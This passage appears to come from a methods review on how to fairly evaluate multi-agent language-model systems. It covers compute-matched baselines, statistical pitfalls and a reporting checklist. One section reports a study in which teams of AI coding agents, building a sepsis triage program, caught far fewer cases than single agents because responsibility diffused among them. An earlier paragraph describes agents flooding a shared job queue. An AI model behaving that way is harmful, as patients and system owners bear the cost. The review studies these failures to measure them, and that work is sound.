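The same study shows how shared habits can look like communication. Its main measure counted any run in which an agent read a value another agent had written. In one version, GPT-5 nano agents did this in 17 of 50 runs but never solved the joint problem. They had mostly picked the same names for their entries, such as "calc" and "temp", overwritten each other's values and then read back the wrong ones. When Abrahamsson and colleagues counted only entries the reader had not written itself, 2 of the 17 runs remained.

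Agents that make similar choices can do damage even without coordinating. In an Anthropic experiment with a shared job queue, agents that had no other way to coordinate flooded the system with requests. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and had 117 jobs accepted. Testing isolated copies of the agents can help explain a failure like this, but doesn't make it less serious.

### Comparisons at equal budgets

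Five agents that discuss a question for three rounds call the model 15 times. If they beat a single call, the reason may be the discussion or the 14 extra calls. A fair test also compares them with one agent that can use all 15 calls, and with a set of independent agents that split 15 calls between them and combine their answers by a simple rule.

Suppose an agent answers 60% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If five such agents made errors independently, their majority answer would be right 68% of the time. On coding tasks with the same success rate, where tests can identify a working solution, at least one of the five would succeed 99% of the time. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real gain is usually smaller, and researchers have to measure it.

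Equal numbers of calls don't mean equal numbers of tokens, because agents in a discussion also have to read each other's messages. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, a method for comparing budgets, calculates how many independent answers would use as many tokens as K agents debating for T rounds:

k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

Here r is the share of an answer's tokens that the model writes, and the prompt makes up the rest. With five agents, three rounds and r = 0.2, the total is 15 + 8 = 23 answers.

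The group and the baseline rarely use exactly the same amount of computation, and they don't need to. Researchers can credit the group with a gain if it beats a baseline that uses at least as much computation. If a baseline does at least as well as the group without using more, they can rule the gain out. In results that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi took from Choi and colleagues (2025), a single answer was right 67.0% of the time and a five-agent debate 71.5%, but a vote on the answers the five agents gave before debating was right 74.7% of the time. The debate appeared to add 4.5 points over a single answer, but most of the benefit came from having five answers.

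The same paper's audit of nine studies found 123 comparisons in which a multi-agent system beat a single answer and the study also reported a repeated-sampling baseline. In 53 of them, the multi-agent system no longer led when compared with that baseline. Only 15 of those 53 leads over a single answer had been clearly larger than noise. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so these proportions don't describe the whole field. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) similarly found that, with equal budgets for thinking tokens, one agent matched or beat five multi-agent designs unless the single agent had trouble using its context.

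Even a baseline given the right amount of computation can be misleading. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave agents running on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, a version of the hidden-profile task with four candidates. Debate found the right candidate 18.2% of the time, against 1.0% for a vote over 30 independent answers that used nearly the same computation. The vote did so badly because each agent's own facts favoured the wrong candidate. The gap is weak evidence that sharing facts helped, because agents that received irrelevant messages from other questions scored 24.8%, and guessing would score 25%. Debate probably helped by disturbing the agents' shared error, though the irrelevant-message condition used 48% more tokens.

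Anthropic's search for software vulnerabilities shows why the groups being compared need the same task as well as the same budget. A swarm of 45 agents running on Mythos Preview, with a shared forum and peer review, reported 266 findings from 27 million tokens. Independent agents reported 21 from 6.5 million. The swarm had nearly 13 times as many findings, or about three times as many per token. But it could search anywhere in the 15 projects, while the independent agents had to search assigned directories. Roughly half of the swarm's findings came from outside those directories, and within them the two methods produced comparable numbers of findings per token.

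The swarm found more than half of what the independent agents found, 12 of the 21 findings. Anthropic still calls the methods largely complementary because they had only those 12 in common. Independent agents that are free to search anywhere would be a better baseline.

### The 260-configuration study

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, compared single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, none newer than GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the independent teams, agents never exchange messages and a final step joins their outputs. Decentralised teams debate, centralised teams work through an orchestrator, and hybrid teams do both. The preprint, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), gives these averages:

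| Design | Success | Turns | Overhead | Messages per turn | Redundancy | Efficiency | Error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 0% | 0 | – | 0.466 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 11.4 | 58% | 0 | 0.48 | 0.234 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 26.1 | 263% | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.132 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 27.7 | 285% | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.120 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 515% | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.074 | 5.1 |

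Two of the measures come directly from the success rates and turns:

overhead = (team's turns − single agent's turns) / single agent's turns

efficiency = team's success rate / (team's turns / single agent's turns)

For centralised teams, overhead is (27.7 − 7.2)/7.2, or 285%, and efficiency is 0.463/3.85, or 0.12. Redundancy, the average similarity of the agents' outputs, was 0.50 for agents that debated and 0.48 for agents that never exchanged a message, so nearly all of this similarity can arise without communication.

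Error amplification is an estimate of how much extra work errors cause, based on the tokens in the logs. It was 17.2 for independent teams, but these teams failed only 1.2 times as often as single agents (63% of tasks compared with 53%). The 17.2 is best quoted with the 1.2, because alone it suggests a much larger difference in failure rates.

Results depended heavily on the task. On a financial analysis benchmark, centralised teams succeeded 63.1% of the time and single agents 34.9%. On a Minecraft planning benchmark, where each step depends on the last, centralised teams succeeded only 28.2% of the time and single agents 56.8%. Independent teams had a success rate 57% higher than single agents on the financial tasks, or about 55%. So about 20 of the 28 points that centralised teams gained over single agents required no communication. The independent teams didn't vote or compare answers,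 and a better way of combining their answers might have gained more.

Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents are unlikely to help once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This threshold correctly predicted whether teams would help in 15 of 16 further configurations. They call it a practical selection rule rather than a universal principle, which seems right because each configuration had only 20 tasks, giving a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

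The budgets are also less equal than they look. The preprint reports matched reasoning tokens for all designs, but also 67.7 successes per 1,000 tokens for single agents and 21.5 for centralised teams, which had almost the same success rate. The two claims can't refer to the same token count, so the matched count probably excludes many of the tokens teams use.

Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the 45% rule on customer-service tasks with a simulated customer. All the tokens a team's agents wrote counted towards one limit, which was about four times what a single agent typically used. Teams did worse than single agents in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and task area that passed the technical checks, and tied in the other. The rule predicted that teams would do better in the two combinations where single agents were clearly below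 45%, but they did worse by 13 and 22 points. However, the agent that planned the work couldn't see the tool definitions, and only a quarter of its orders to change data went through exactly as written. The study is therefore better evidence against this team design than against teams in general.

Yang and Shi also point out that chance can produce such a rule. Suppose single agents and teams all truly succeed half the time. A single agent that scores 40% by bad luck makes the team look 10 points better, and one that scores 60% by good luck makes it look 10 points worse. Teams then seem to help weak agents and hurt strong ones. To avoid this, Yang and Shi estimated each model's ability from task areas other than the one where they measured the gain. The result was too uncertain to show whether gains really fall as ability rises.

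### Does working in a team make agents less safe?

Extra computation is an unlikely explanation when a team does worse than one agent. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. The comparison covered five models, with about 30 runs for each model and setup.

In one task, agents built a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient, but meeting both targets was impossible. The safety score was the share of cases caught. With Mythos Preview, the team's score was about 59 percentage points below the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

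The models ranked differently on a second task, a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps were 12 to 17. The first task alone would have suggested that stronger models make less safe teams, and the second nearly the opposite. In a third set of tasks, writing consulting proposals, Opus 4.1 had the clearest gap.

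Srinivasan and colleagues then tried several ways to close the gap. Peer review and a group chat didn't work reliably. The most effective approach was to have the manager write a safety specification and make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole system. The comparison included a single agent whose prompt also stressed responsibility for safety. Without that agent, the effect of a safety reminder could have been mistaken for an improvement in how the team worked.

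The proposed explanation is diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a problem to the others. Team members tested the complete program, noticed harm or tried to fix it less often than single agents did. In the sepsis task, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average across the models. Accounting for these three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points, so they statistically explain 84% of the original difference. In the recommender task, they consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

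The 84% is probably less reliable than it looks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled the behaviours after being told how well each run had turned out, so the labels may partly reflect the result they are meant to explain. It had to support each label with a quotation, which limits this problem. The experiment also didn't assign the behaviours at random.

Agents in the basic team did not message each other directly, and each coder worked on its own part. The gap could therefore come from splitting up the job rather than from having several agents. To test this, researchers could give one agent the manager's eight subtasks in turn, with a fresh context for each.

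### Counting runs and fixing choices

A run with 50 messages doesn't provide 50 independent pieces of evidence, because each message responds to earlier ones. The effective number of observations is roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the total number of messages, m is the number per run and ρ is how strongly messages in the same run are correlated. Take ten runs of 50 messages and a hypothetical correlation of 0.2. The 500 messages are then worth about 46 independent ones, and the margin of error on a rate of 50% is 14 points instead of 4. The simplest solution is to calculate one result per run and count runs, as Abrahamsson and colleagues do.

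Runs can also be related because they share a task or benchmark. Yang and Shi ran each task three times and grouped those runs when calculating margins of error. When Kim and colleagues accounted for their 260 configurations coming from only six benchmarks, some standard errors nearly tripled, and the interaction behind the 45% threshold was no longer statistically significant.

A direct way to measure noise is to compare two setups that should perform the same. In *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?*, Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026) tested systems in which agents share a record of failed attempts. On the first attempt the record is empty and can't help, yet one system beat another by 18 points over 100 tasks, a statistically significant difference. When they repeated the test, the same system was 3 points behind. Seven of ten published coordination gains were smaller than the differences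 they saw, but those gains came from other models and benchmarks, where the noise may be lower.

Researchers also need to choose the main measure before they see the results. With 20 independent measures and no real effect, there is a 64% chance that at least one will be significant at the 5% level. Abrahamsson and colleagues exchanged digital fingerprints of their plans and data before they exchanged results, so that any later changes could be detected.

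The plan should also state the rules for excluding runs. In one version of the shared-store experiment, the software rejected replies that had text before the data in the required format. Claude Haiku 4.5 often wrote such text, which made all 50 of its runs invalid. With a more tolerant rule and the original prompts, all 50 runs were valid, and agents read each other's entries in all of them.

Changing one sentence of the prompt, so that it no longer told GPT-6 Astra agents to check their workspace again before submitting, reduced the number of runs in which they read each other's entries from 50 of 50 to 1 of 50. A claim that a model "coordinates spontaneously" therefore needs support from several reasonable prompts, as well as several seeds and models.

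A disagreement between measures can be the most useful result. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026), removing communication lowered the coordination score more than any other change tested. General progress fell from 13.8% to 11.6% for Gemini but rose from 7.3% to 8.3% for Gemma. Someone who reported only general progress would have concluded that communication hardly mattered.

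### A reporting checklist

Not every item applies to every claim. For example, a study of conventions may have no outsiders to harm, but it still needs isolated copies.

| What to report | Failure it catches |
|---|---|
| The group property, the members, the time span and the result that would refute the claim | A striking episode that no evidence could count against |
| How well agents do when they know only the time step | A task that needs no coordination |
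| Human messages and the instructions that owners wrote | Human steering mistaken for the agents' own behaviour |
| Agreement between isolated copies with the same prompts and tools | Shared training mistaken for interaction |
| Results for one agent and for independent agents at an equal or larger budget | Extra computation mistaken for teamwork |
| The effect of replacing a message with a plausible one from another run | Messages that change nothing |
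| Results with independently made partners | A private convention that works only between copies |
| Payoffs for everyone affected, including outsiders | Collusion counted as cooperation |
| For information measures, results on shuffled data and a correction for short runs | Synergy that comes from habits or small samples |
| Agreement with human coders who don't know the condition or outcome | Labels that reflect what the judge expected |
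| The number of independent runs, and margins of error based on them | Many messages from a few runs treated as strong evidence |
| The difference between setups that should be equivalent | Ordinary variation reported as an effect |
| The main measure and analysis, with proof that they predate the data | A measure chosen because it gave the desired answer |
| All excluded runs, and the result if they count as failures | A formatting rule that decides the outcome |
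| Results for several prompts, seeds and models | An effect of one sentence, one lucky seed or one model |
| Every measure calculated, including those that disagree | One favourable number that hides the others |
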